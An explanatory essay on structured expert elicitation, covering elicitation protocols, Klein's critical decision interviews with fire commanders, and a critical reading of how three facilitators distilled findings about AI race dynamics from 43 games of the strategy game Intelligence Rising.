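# Structured expert elicitation: turning practitioners' experience into evidence about AI futures

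## What structured expert elicitation is and why it is used for AI futures

Structured expert elicitation is a planned, documented procedure for collecting what experienced people know and combining their answers into findings or probabilities. A trained person, the elicitor, prepares the questions, puts them to the experts and records the replies, but supplies no answers. Much of the literature calls this person a "facilitator", but in wargaming that word means the person who runs the game and decides what follows from the players' moves. Some of the experts are researchers, and others are practitioners, whose knowledge comes from doing the work, such as an engineer who defends a company's network.

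The method developed in systems theory and decision analysis in the mid-twentieth century. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) lists the Delphi study among its first forms. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US Environmental Protection Agency have since used elicitation. Organizations usually use it when they have to make a decision before better data are available.

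### Two products

In July 2014, five health experts met for a day to judge how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. O'Hagan (2019) describes the workshop in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. He led it for a project commissioned by the Department of Health. The workshop produced a probability distribution, a curve that gives the chance of the true value falling in any range. For instance, the experts put the chance of a rise above 4% at one in five.

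Elicitation can also produce statements in words about patterns and causes, without a probability distribution. Knol and colleagues discuss a study of genetically modified oilseed crops in which the investigators interviewed experts individually about what existing risk assessments might be leaving out, and identified two areas where too little was known.

Sources differ on whether "structured expert elicitation" includes qualitative findings. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), written for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, reserves the term for quantitative judgements and treats qualitative input as consultation or deliberation. Knol and colleagues use the term more broadly, so calling interviews with game facilitators an elicitation follows their usage and extends ISPOR's. Most of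 the written guidance, however, concerns numbers. *Review of SEE guidelines*, which tabulates the advice of sixteen published guidelines, deliberately excludes any that do not deal with explicitly probabilistic judgements. An analyst who wants qualitative findings can use the same procedure but will find much less guidance on how to apply it.

### From the question to the record

Elicitations follow protocols, fixed sequences of steps that differ in detail but share most of their stages. The first stage is framing the question. For example, O'Hagan's client wanted the number of long-term conditions among the very old in 2035, which is the product of the rate in 2012, the change in the rate and the future population. Good data existed for the 2012 rate and the future population, so O'Hagan asked the experts only about the change in the rate.

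Knol and colleagues cite research in which slightly rephrasing a question changed numerical answers by 4 to 15%. Numbers in the question are a particular hazard. O'Hagan asked about 180 people on his training courses how probable it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims, and how probable it was that they had more than 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Psychologists call this anchoring, and elicitors try to avoid it by keeping figures out of their questions. Neutral phrasing also avoids presuppositions, so "What did the companies do with their test results?" is safer than "Why did the companies hide their test results?"

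The next step is to choose the experts. O'Hagan recommends four to eight, while practitioners cited by Knol and colleagues want at least six and see little gain beyond twelve. Who the experts are probably matters more than how many there are. For a study of ultrafine particles in air, the organisers asked published authors to nominate colleagues and invited those with the most nominations. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, warn that peer recommendations can produce a panel of people who think alike. For group work, O'Hagan would leave out anyone who will naturally defer to another member.

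The elicitor then briefs and trains the panel. People judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind, which favours recent evidence and evidence they helped produce. To counter this, the experts in O'Hagan's workshop had a dossier of all the relevant evidence, which they could add to beforehand and consulted throughout. Training takes time (O'Hagan's took much of the morning, including a practice run), but skipping it is risky. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a Delphi study that asked for probabilities, it emailed instructions to the experts, and the replies showed that experts had either not read or not understood them.

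Each expert then answers alone. In O'Hagan's workshop, the experts first wrote down the lowest and highest values they found plausible. The elicitor tested these limits by asking whether they would think a report was mistaken if it put the true value just outside their range. If they wouldn't, the range was too narrow. The experts then gave a median, the value they thought the truth was equally likely to fall above or below, and quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Starting with the extremes is meant to counter overconfidence. In some studies, ranges that people called 95% certain contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

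Elicitation usually starts with private answers because group discussion can distort experts' judgements. The first figure spoken aloud would anchor everyone else, junior people defer to senior ones, a forceful speaker can sway the group without knowing more than the others, and groups drift towards whatever all their members can accept. Private answers also provide a baseline. If the group later agrees on a much narrower range than its members first gave, and nothing in the discussion accounts for the change, the elicitor has grounds to suspect groupthink. Only one of the sixteen guidelines in *Review of SEE guidelines* recommends going straight to a group.

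During discussion, the elicitor acts partly as a chair. O'Hagan's checklist includes drawing in the quiet members, limiting the talkative ones and ending a line of argument once it starts to repeat itself. The elicitor also asks for the reasons behind each answer and has the experts confirm a summary of where they disagree. When counting how many experts hold a view, it is easy to forget that two people making the same argument do not make it twice as strong.

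Aggregation, the step that turns several answers into one, works by calculation or by discussion. The usual calculation is a weighted average,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives, wᵢ is that expert's weight and the weights sum to one. If three equally weighted experts say 10%, 20% and 60%, the result is 30%. O'Hagan objects that nobody on the panel believes 30%, so it is unclear whose probability it is. His alternative is to have the group agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. Soares and colleagues point out the opposite danger, that a search for consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. With answers in words there is nothing to average. Knol and colleagues see discussion as effectively the only way to reconcile them, though analysts can also leave the rival accounts standing and compare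 them as scenarios.

The last stage is to document the questions, the individual answers, the reasons and the changes between rounds, usually without names. O'Hagan's own record shows why readers need this. Only one of his five experts had individually given a rise above 4% less than a 25% chance, yet the group settled on 20%. He questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote those reasons down, and he concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the result is defensible.

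### Five protocols

Soares and colleagues compare five protocols that health researchers have used. The protocols differ mainly in how much contact the experts have with each other and in who or what combines their judgments. The second row mentions seed questions, which are questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn.

| Protocol | How the experts answer | Contact between experts | How the answers become one |
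|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF (Sheffield elicitation framework) | Alone, then as a group | Full discussion, led by the elicitor | The group agrees on an impartial observer's view |
| Cooke's classical model | Alone | None required | Weighted average; experts who do better on seed questions count for more |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Alone, twice | Discussion between the two rounds | Average of the second answers, with equal or unequal weights |
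| Modified Delphi | Alone, in two or more rounds | Anonymous summaries only | Average after a fixed number of rounds |
| MRC (UK Medical Research Council) reference protocol | Alone | None in the standard version | Average with equal weights |

Nobody knows which of these protocols is most accurate. A proper test would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and ask them questions whose answers later become known. O'Hagan calls this a neglected area of research. He helped develop SHELF and prefers discussion because it lets experts share what they know. Bojke and colleagues, who wrote the MRC protocol, prefer that experts answer separately. In their simulation experiments, they found no evidence that people who revised an estimate after seeing the group's summary were more or less accurate than people who didn't. They also report a lack of empirical evidence behind almost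 every choice of method, so the protocols rest mostly on careful professional judgement.

### Why AI futures invite the method

Risk analysts in nuclear power break an accident down into component failures and estimate each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this method transfers badly to AI. General-purpose systems working in open-ended settings have no bounded list of ways to fail. For some scenarios, such as people losing control of an AI system, there are no similar past events to count. Tests of AI models show whether a capability exists, but not how often somebody will use it or with what result.

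Attackers and defenders in computer security also change their practices from month to month, so a model of one typical attack can be out of date before anyone has checked it. A panel of practitioners can at least describe current practice.

Practitioners also have information that outsiders do not see. Participants in the workshop worried that developers highlight successes and under-report failures, and public trackers of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. Companies keep much of their internal testing private, and governments classify their deliberations. Practitioners may be able to describe a general pattern without sharing the documents behind it, particularly if promised anonymity. In one food-safety elicitation that Knol and colleagues describe, the organisers left the experts' names out of the publication so that the experts would feel free to contradict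 their colleagues or their own earlier views.

The number of experts varies widely between studies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts in 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each of many AI risks would be over five years. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws on nine cybersecurity experts.

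The conditions that make elicitation attractive for AI futures also make it weaker. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to calibrate on, and that few people know both a field such as cyber defence and the current state of AI. They see elicitation partly as a way to compensate for poor testing, and warn that relying on it too heavily moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement without reducing it. Knol and colleagues write that experts "cannot make up knowledge that does not exist yet". Elicitation is therefore most useful where practitioners have seen something similar to what they are asked about, but it is hard to say how similar it must be.

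### From event to claim

A practitioner's experience reaches a forecast in several steps. The practitioner remembers an event and reports it, analysts turn such reports into a finding, and someone uses the finding to make a claim about the future. Suppose that in a strategy game about AI, a player in the role of a company chief hides a worrying test result from regulators. A year later the facilitator remembers the concealment, but perhaps not the session in which another player disclosed everything. Asked how companies behave, the facilitator says "they tend to hide things". Analysts hear something similar from two of the facilitator's colleagues and record the finding that companies in a race conceal bad results. A policy paper then claims that real companies will do so.

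The stages of elicitation protect some of these links better than others. A dossier of session notes can correct errors of memory that careful questioning alone cannot. Neutral wording and private answers protect what experts report. Discussion and a full record help readers judge the finding. Knol and colleagues caution, however, that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the probability that it is right, and that one panel's results cannot predict what a different panel would say. Three facilitators who ran the same game together also provide less evidence than three independent witnesses would.

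Good procedure can establish what the facilitators saw and believe, but it can't establish the last link, which is whether real executives behave like people playing executives. Only outside evidence can settle that: records of comparable real events, experts' scores on seed questions or, eventually, the outcome.

When experts give a probability, most of the reasoning behind it is hidden. An expert who answers "20%" has moved privately from remembered events to a claim about the future, perhaps in a few seconds, and the written reasons are the only record of how.

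## Fire commanders interviewed about past emergencies

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to record the reasoning that a probability alone leaves out. Their small research firm in Ohio was working for the US Army, which wanted to know how experienced people make decisions under extreme time pressure. They studied fireground commanders, the officers who decide where crews and equipment go at a fire. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports 29 interviews with 26 officers, who had at least 12 years' experience and an average of 23.

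The team's initial hypothesis, which it thought radical, was that commanders would compare just two options because they wouldn't have time to weigh many. Serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on call, so the team relied on commanders' memories instead. It adapted the critical incident technique, a way of analysing jobs through accounts of specific events, which the psychologist John Flanagan had published in 1954.

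Klein's firm later used versions of the interview with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers, and named it the critical decision method. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) sets out the procedure at length. A later journal article, *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989), presents it as Flanagan's technique with added questions about how experts read a situation. Researchers were still using the method decades later, for instance with sixteen firefighters in *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*.

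### The interview, step by step

An interview takes about two hours and usually covers one event. An interview from the original study, about a basement fire in an apartment building, shows how the process works.

The elicitor first asks for a recent incident that tested the commander, preferably one that someone less experienced might have handled badly. Klein and MacGregor explain that experts do routine work so automatically that they can say little about it, while in a completely new situation they have no expertise to draw on. The most informative incidents lie in between. The commander in this example picked the apartment fire because the situation had changed so abruptly.

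The commander then told the whole story, from the alarm onwards, before the interviewer asked any detailed questions. Klein and colleagues found that officers cooperated more when the interviewer began by listening. On the way to the call, the commander suspected a trash fire. He walked past the front of the building and saw no smoke. At the back he went down to the basement and found flames in the laundry chute, already spreading past the ceiling. He sent a hose to the second floor, then discovered that the fire had passed the third floor and saw smoke coming out of the eaves at the front. He called a second alarm, which brings more crews, and planned to have them search for residents.

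Next, the elicitor goes back over the story and builds a timeline, with rough durations and a note of what the commander could see or had been told at each stage. Going through the events again also helps people remember more of them. On the timeline the elicitor marks decision points, the moments when the commander could have done something else, whether or not he thought of it at the time. The apartment fire has three:

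- At the front of the building, he could have evacuated it instead of looking further.
- In the basement, he could have kept looking, attacked the fire there, attacked it from a higher floor or evacuated.
- When he saw smoke at the eaves, he could have sent hoses to the fourth floor, begun an evacuation with the crew he had or called for more crews.

The elicitor then asks what the commander noticed at each decision point, what he was trying to achieve, which other options he considered, how he chose and how long it took. Klein and colleagues avoided simply asking why he did something, because people tend to answer that by speculating about their motives. In the basement, this commander had judged that he could contain the fire. He saw only one option, because flames climbing a shaft have to be hit from above. When he saw the smoke at the eaves, he no longer thought he could contain the fire.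 He pictured it climbing the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the hall towards the front. His goal changed from putting the fire out to getting people out, and he now had to keep the front stairway clear, though it had hardly mattered before.

The last questions are hypothetical. The original guide asked how a less experienced officer might have acted. Klein and MacGregor add "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the expert had not taken a certain action. An interviewer could ask the commander at the apartment fire what would have happened if he had attacked the flames in the basement. His reasoning implies that this would have done little good, since the fire had already reached the first floor and was still climbing.

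Asking about another house fire, the elicitors wanted to know whether anyone would have sent the hoses round to the back. The commander replied that people who should know better did this too often, to reduce the risk to their crews. Water from the back drives the fire further into the house. He made exceptions for an empty house, a house not worth saving, or a fire that endangered neighbouring buildings. A few minutes of questioning had drawn out the reasons for the rule "hit the fire at its source" and the limits on it.

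These answers are judgements, whereas the other answers in the interview are recollections. In a study of AI futures, an elicitor might similarly ask the facilitator of an AI strategy game what the other players would have done if one company had published its test results. The answer may be well informed, but it is close to a forecast, and no record of the session can confirm it.

### How accounts became findings

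Klein and colleagues collected 32 incidents, 29 of them fires. They counted a week-long fire at an oil pumping station as three incidents, and two officers' versions of another fire as two. They coded each decision point separately, 156 in all, or about five per incident. For each one, they recorded the available options, the time taken, the time pressure, the experience needed and how the commander decided. Analyzing each incident took three to seven hours.

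| How the commander decided | Pumping station | Other incidents | Share of all 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype: recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action | 10 | 114 | 79% |
| Analog: remembered one particular past event | 0 | 3 | 2% |
| Deliberated: consciously compared options | 8 | 10 | 12% |
| Constructed: worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 | 7% |

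The analysts tried two more categories and found no cases of either. One was choosing from options supplied by someone else, which is how laboratories usually study decisions. The other was following a rule that a complete novice could apply safely. The analysts had also expected many analogs, where a commander drew on a specific past incident, but they found only three. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen into the street, and moved the crowd back. Mostly, the commanders had seen so many similar fires that no single one stood out.

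Klein and colleagues add the analogs to the prototypes, which gives 127 decision points, or 81%. That share depends heavily on what they counted as a decision. The commanders rarely felt that they were choosing anything and usually couldn't name an alternative. The elicitors then asked what a novice might foolishly have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. If this produced at least two options, the moment counted as a decision point. So when only the elicitor could think of an alternative, the moment still counted, as a case in which the commander had considered a single option. A stricter rule would have lowered the 81%. It would have had less effect on the number of conscious comparisons. There were only ten of these outside the pumping station, although the incidents were chosen for their difficulty.

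Klein and colleagues didn't measure how often two coders would put the same decision in the same category, saying that formal checks weren't feasible with so many incidents. Instead, another interviewer criticised each analysis and the two lead researchers reread it. That would catch slips, but people who have worked out the categories together can overlook the same errors. Much of the coding relied on inference. The analysts judged time pressure largely from the timeline, and they admit they had trouble telling a rule from a prototype. The published totals also differ slightly, with 18 conscious comparisons in the tables and 16 in the discussion.

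### Recognition-primed decision-making

The elicitors had expected the commanders to compare pairs of options, but the commanders mostly considered only one. This gives the result some credibility, because elicitors who lead their subjects would normally lead them towards the answers they expect. The elicitors also asked about deliberation first, and turned to other explanations only when they found no deliberation.

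Klein and colleagues called their explanation recognition-primed decision-making. A commander recognises a situation as typical of a kind he has met many times, and so has a sense of which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. Klein and MacGregor describe three forms of the process, none of which involves comparing options side by side. In the simplest, the commander carries out the usual response at once; their example is the second alarm at the apartment fire. If he has time, he first imagines carrying out the response and looks for problems. If he finds a serious problem, he adapts the response or moves on to the next most typical one.

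The third form appears in the rescue of a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. A standard rescue strap had the same drawback. He looked for another way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough to explain to the crew. Less than a minute after he began considering options, he remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind.

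But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide, not how well, so the model does not imply that the first workable idea is the best one.

The commanders at the pumping station had no similar experience to compare the situation with. A tank had ruptured in midwinter and the oil had caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies from six small towns had to coordinate. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and took the third off to plan. They then brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and who saw at once what was needed. Most of the slow decisions in the study come from this fire, and the officers usually made them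 in groups. The contrast fits the model, but inexperience, group discussion and a longer timescale were all present in this single event, so we can't tell which of them made the commanders deliberate.

### Reliability

One could test the method's reliability by interviewing a commander twice about the same incident and comparing the accounts. Klein and colleagues interviewed three officers twice, but about different incidents each time. They also had two officers' accounts of the same fire, but treated them as different perspectives. The study therefore has no figure for how consistent a commander's account is from one interview to the next. Flanagan's older technique has a similar weakness, and AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US agency for healthcare research, lists questionable reliability among its disadvantages.

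One incident shows how much an account can change when it is used as evidence. An officer was spraying water on a fire inside a house when he ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. In the main text of the study, the officer has no idea what is going on and credits a "sixth sense". The analysts infer that he reacted to a mismatch, because the water had not cooled the room as it should have and the room was too quiet for such heat. In the fuller account in the appendix, he points to the mismatch himself, saying "The quietness got me." In that version he also stays inside after giving the order, because he believes one of his men is missing, and jumps out of a window as the floor gives way.

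The model fits both versions, but they differ on whether the commander knew what had alarmed him, which is the sort of thing the interviews were meant to reveal. He was also describing a fire from ten years earlier.

### Memory and the choice of incidents

The main objection to the method is that commanders pick memorable incidents, and nobody can check their accounts. In the fireground study, 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. Klein and MacGregor themselves warn that people recall vivid and recent events more easily, and that an elicitor's questions can shape what an expert recalls.

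Klein and colleagues reply that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones. Difficult incidents should also involve more deliberation than ordinary ones, so choosing them would make the finding less likely. And when the interviewers suggested other options, the officers firmly denied having considered them.

The argument about difficulty is good, but these incidents were also urgent. At 97% of the decision points, the situation could get worse if the commander waited, and urgency discourages people from comparing options. The finding may therefore hold only for urgent decisions, and Klein and colleagues claim no more than that.

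When choosing incidents, Klein and MacGregor look for errors too, but they favour cases that went well because of the expert's skill. They also observe that people like to tell the stories they are proudest of. Such stories can show how recognition works when it succeeds, but not how often it misleads people, which depends partly on whether the job gives them a fair chance to learn from their mistakes.

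Outside evidence can confirm some of what a commander reports. Some fire departments' incident reports include a timeline, and tests the day after the overpass rescue confirmed that fastening the harness from behind would have strained the woman's back. But no document records whether a commander briefly considered a second option, which is what the study's main finding is about. If he made a quick comparison and forgot it, his interview would sound the same as if he had never made one. Klein and colleagues concede that the officers' recall may be inaccurate, and they offer the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for their model.

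## Three facilitators' reflections on 43 games of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI, teams announce their moves or send them privately to the facilitator. Someone could have written these moves down at the time, which would have made it possible to check the facilitator's later memory of them, unlike a fire commander's memory of a half-second thought.

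*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects what three facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led the three through a structured elicitation. Unlike Klein's commanders, who recalled real fires, these facilitators recalled invented crises, so using their findings requires an extra inference from what players did to what governments and companies would do.

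### How the game works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), began the project after joining a three-person role-play about AI in Oxford in 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play "did not end well". In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) points out that expert surveys record what people believe but not why. He finds workshops, scenarios and role-plays more promising, provided they are realistic and draw on data.

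Two teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, one American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). Each turn covers two years, and a session of about four hours often reaches ten to fourteen years into the future.

In each turn, a team assigns its AI researchers to projects and takes two further actions, which can be almost anything, such as a treaty, a blockade or a recruitment drive. At least one of the two must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, slides that explain the rules to players. The research projects follow a technology tree, a chart in which earlier advances unlock later ones. The tree leads up to radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

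Suppose the Chinese government secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research. The facilitator takes both sides' cyber power into account and rolls several dice, counting each five or six as a success, then privately tells the Chinese team what it has obtained. Alphabet's players may not learn of the theft until the last turn, when a rival turns out to be level with them.

A team wins by building transformative AI safely or by keeping one of its resources (military, diplomatic, cyber or financial) three points ahead of everyone else's for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone develops transformative AI without enough safety work. The facilitator usually rolls dice to decide whether a system is safe.

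Much therefore depends on the facilitator. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) write in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that the results of the early, freeform version depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". The later version has more rules, but the three facilitators still differed over matters such as how to handle a government's attempt to nationalise a company.

The designers meant the game mainly for teaching. One of the purposes CSER lists for it is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to policy teams and students. Players of the freeform version also had instructions not to be too conservative, so that about one in ten of their actions would be something they gave only a 10% chance of happening. A game like this is good for finding out what could happen, but how often something happens in it is a poor guide to how likely it is in the world.

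### From the games to three private lists

The three facilitators were Avin, who ran 20 games; the computer scientist James Fox, who ran 19; and Ross Gruetzemacher, who teaches business analytics at Wichita State University and ran 15. These add up to more than 43 because ten games had two or three facilitators. Only one of the three could say what had happened in each of the other 33 games.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the date, the kind of group, any changes to the rules and an account of the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages. The form also had a section for ranking eleven themes by prominence, including espionage, military threats and agreements between states or companies. The facilitators completed 17 forms, covering 40% of the games. They also wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. At least fifteen or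 so games had neither a form nor a report, and for those the facilitators had only their memories and whatever survived of the online materials.

Saeri gave each facilitator a refresher document made from that person's own forms. He left out the forms about games that the others had run, which helped to keep the three sets of recollections apart at this stage. He then led a discussion in which the facilitators agreed on three questions:

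- What key insights about AI's role and impact over the next ten years do decision-makers and policymakers need to hear?
- Which storylines, strategies or player behaviours recurred in the games?
- How had running the game changed the facilitators' own views about the future of AI?

Each facilitator answered alone, in bullet points. In a final session, Saeri put the answers on a virtual whiteboard as sticky notes. Together, the three facilitators sorted the notes into groups, discussed a label for each group and added observations as they talked.

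This follows the usual order of private answers first and discussion afterwards, but the questions have weaknesses. The first doesn't mention the game, so a facilitator could answer it from the news or from other research. The second asks for patterns straight away, whereas Klein's elicitors took a commander through one fire, minute by minute, before anyone generalised. Each facilitator had to recall up to 20 games and decide what counted as recurring before writing anything down. The refresher documents would have helped, but only for the games that had forms.

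The executive summary of the study's preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), calls Saeri, the elicitor, "an independent party". He had not facilitated the games, which makes him more independent than the other three. But he is a co-author who worked on the analysis and helped to revise the text, so he had a stake in the elicitation producing something worth publishing. A full record would let readers judge how hard he pressed the facilitators, but the journal version gives the three questions and the final groups without the individual lists, the sticky notes or any disagreements over the sorting.

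### What clustering keeps and loses

Clustering means sorting written answers into groups and labelling each group. It quickly shows where several people have noticed the same thing. For the second question, it produced 25 recurring trends under twelve labels. Six of the labels cover only one trend each, so half of the clusters do little more than add a heading to a published statement.

The result doesn't show how many facilitators contributed to a cluster, or how many games each had in mind. Two matching notes might come from separate games, or from one game that both facilitators watched. The facilitators also sorted their own notes, which let them explain what they had meant, but nobody from outside checked whether the labels fitted. A second group could have sorted the same notes without seeing the first result, and any differences would have shown how much the clusters depended on who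 did the sorting.

One cluster shows how a statement can grow before publication. The original notes are unpublished, so the earliest available version is an entry in the table of results, under the heading "Bad losers". According to this entry, in "quite a few games" the runner-up in the technology race, usually a government and a company working together, attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI. In the example, China and Tencent launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet.

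The cluster's label, "Races are destabilising", omits both the reference to games and the qualifier "quite a few". In answering the third question, the facilitators say they have become much more worried about a military conflict over AI because they have observed that the runner-up "will likely feel justified" in attacking. Here they are discussing states rather than players. The abstract lists the destabilising effects of AI races among the study's key strategic considerations, but adds that these come from a simulated environment.

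A team that is about to lose Intelligence Rising has little reason not to attack, because the session ends soon after its rival wins by deploying a safe system. A real government that attacked would have to live with the retaliation. The facilitators also argue that a government might attack because, without a treaty protecting other countries' autonomy, it could see a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its existence. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on the game, so readers should assess it on its merits. The games add little support for it, though they may have prompted it.

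### The five insights the facilitators agreed on

In answer to the first question, the facilitators agreed on the five insights they thought most important:

1. AI poses a wide range of risks to society, from disinformation today to catastrophes that could threaten human survival.
2. AI can destabilise society severely even before it becomes radically transformative.
3. A few companies, and the states that govern them, have most of the power to steer AI, partly because the most advanced models need so much computing power.
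4. Governments and the public will always be dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they slow progress or prepare for what is coming.
5. Cooperation is a major challenge, because every powerful actor is tempted to treat AI as a race.

Only the last two rest mainly on what happened in the games. The facilitators support the first two with published research and general reasoning, without describing any games. For the third, they discuss where AI researchers chose to work, who was buying chips and how far Nvidia was ahead of its competitors. Their one observation from play is that, in early freeform games, teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome.

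The first three insights may still be right, and all three were common views among AI researchers. But an elicitation about 43 games adds no evidence for them. A policymaker who reads that they emerged from almost 200 hours of play could easily think it does.

The fourth and fifth are much more detailed. Government players tended to respond to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies pursued large-scale job automation. Governments that acted firmly on safety early in a game sometimes drifted to other goals in later turns.

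In most games, states raced through companies that they funded or bought from. In "a large minority" they raced directly, which often required nationalising a company or forming a partnership with one. Negotiations near the end usually failed for lack of time, and when teams did sign an agreement, someone often broke it in the closing minutes.

### How often is "often"?

The twelve clusters answer the second question. The table below gives the main patterns from them and from the accompanying text. The last column lists rules or facilitator decisions that could affect the result.

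| Pattern | Frequency given | Relevant rule or ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Teams say one thing in public and do another in secret | Most games | One action per turn may be secret |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | "Quite a few games" | A rival wins if it deploys a safe system |
| Governments and companies from the same country work together | None given | The teams start out separate |
| Teams break agreements to slow down or share development | Common, in the few games with such an agreement | The facilitator may privately ask each party whether it will defect |
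| Government policy is slow and reactive | "Usually" | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games | Research capacity depends partly on computing power |
| US elections that bring in a Republican president disrupt earlier agreements | "Usually" | An election every two turns, decided by dice and circumstances |
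| A team delays deployment over safety concerns | Never | The facilitator offers the choice in almost all games |

The last row is the most useful. When a team was ready to deploy transformative AI, the facilitator almost always asked explicitly whether it wanted to wait, and imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so. A decision to wait is a definite event that can be counted, and it is easy to remember correctly because a team that stopped at the last moment would have stood out. The result is more striking because many of the players already knew and cared about AI safety.

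This evidence is still limited, partly because Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many teams faced the choice. If 40 did, and each had a 7% chance of delaying, the probability that none would delay is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%. A count of zero would then make a rate much above 7% unlikely, but only for similar players under similar rules. Teams faced the choice near the end of the game. Waiting could not win them the game, and it risked letting a rival deploy first. A real decision would involve lawyers, a board and a government, and would have no fixed finishing time.

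The facilitators also say that players sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. They give no figures for these early pauses and think the pauses may be less realistic. Together, the two observations suggest that waiting is easier while the most advanced technology is still out of reach. That seems believable, but to judge it, a reader would need to know how many games had an early pause and how those games ended.

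Most of the other findings are stated in words like "often", "usually" and "common" rather than numbers. The abstract lists international agreements as a recurring theme, while the table of clusters refers to "the few games" with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. Both statements can be true if most of the agreements were weaker ones. Counts would show whether they were, and some probably exist, because agreements were one of the eleven themes that facilitators ranked on the forms. Even a tally from 17 games would have been more informative than "recurring", but the study doesn't include one.

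Readers can use the list of games in the appendix to check and correct the paper's counts, but they could not tell if the facilitators misremembered how many games ended in an attack. For example, the main text divides the 38 games played outside conferences into 22 paid and 17 unpaid, which adds up to 39. The preprint has the same split. According to the appendix, 22 of all 43 games were paid, including one at a conference, so the correct split is 21 and 17. This error affects none of the findings.

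### Findings that the rules helped to produce

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early on regulation or foresight. They report that in most games the companies progressed too fast for governments to plan for. The companies' speed was a design choice, so the players can't confirm it, but the failure to act early came from the players, who could have done otherwise.

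The game's design may partly explain even this failure. A government team has two actions per turn and four to six turns, so it gets at most twelve actions in about a decade to deal with rivals, elections, the economy and AI. The technology tree gives teams ready-made advances to pursue, but government players have to think up policies themselves. The facilitators report that these players often struggled to be inventive.

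In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree", based on recent research into governing advanced AI. They left games that used it out of the study, which was reasonable because mixing the two versions would have obscured the patterns. They may now be able to compare the versions. If government players are much less reactive with a policy tree, then the reactivity found in the study was largely due to the lack of a menu of policies.

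Global stability is a similar case. It starts at seven out of ten and, in the example given, drops to two or three by the fourth turn, mainly because of US-China hostility and problems caused by new AI products. The designers wrote many of those problems into the game as "concerns" that players must deal with or suffer from, so some decline is the default.

The effect of a facilitator's ruling can be harder to spot than that of a written rule. One finding is that people accept the complete nationalisation of AI companies in China but not in the West, and that this often gives China an advantage. In the accompanying example, when the American team tries this, the facilitator requires extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. That may be a sensible reading of American politics, but the facilitators held it before play began, and repeating it over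 many games doesn't make it better supported.

A finding from the game can also follow from probability alone, in which case nobody has to play to discover it. The facilitators found that more than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn, and that the story ended badly if any of the systems was unsafe. Each team rolls separately. If two teams each have a 70% chance of a safe system, the chance that both are safe is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and with three teams it falls to 34%. The odds might worsen in the same way in reality, at least if the systems failed for unrelated reasons.

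The facilitators matched most of the trends with the relevant game mechanic in their table, which makes this kind of checking possible. They do not say which findings would hold under different rules.

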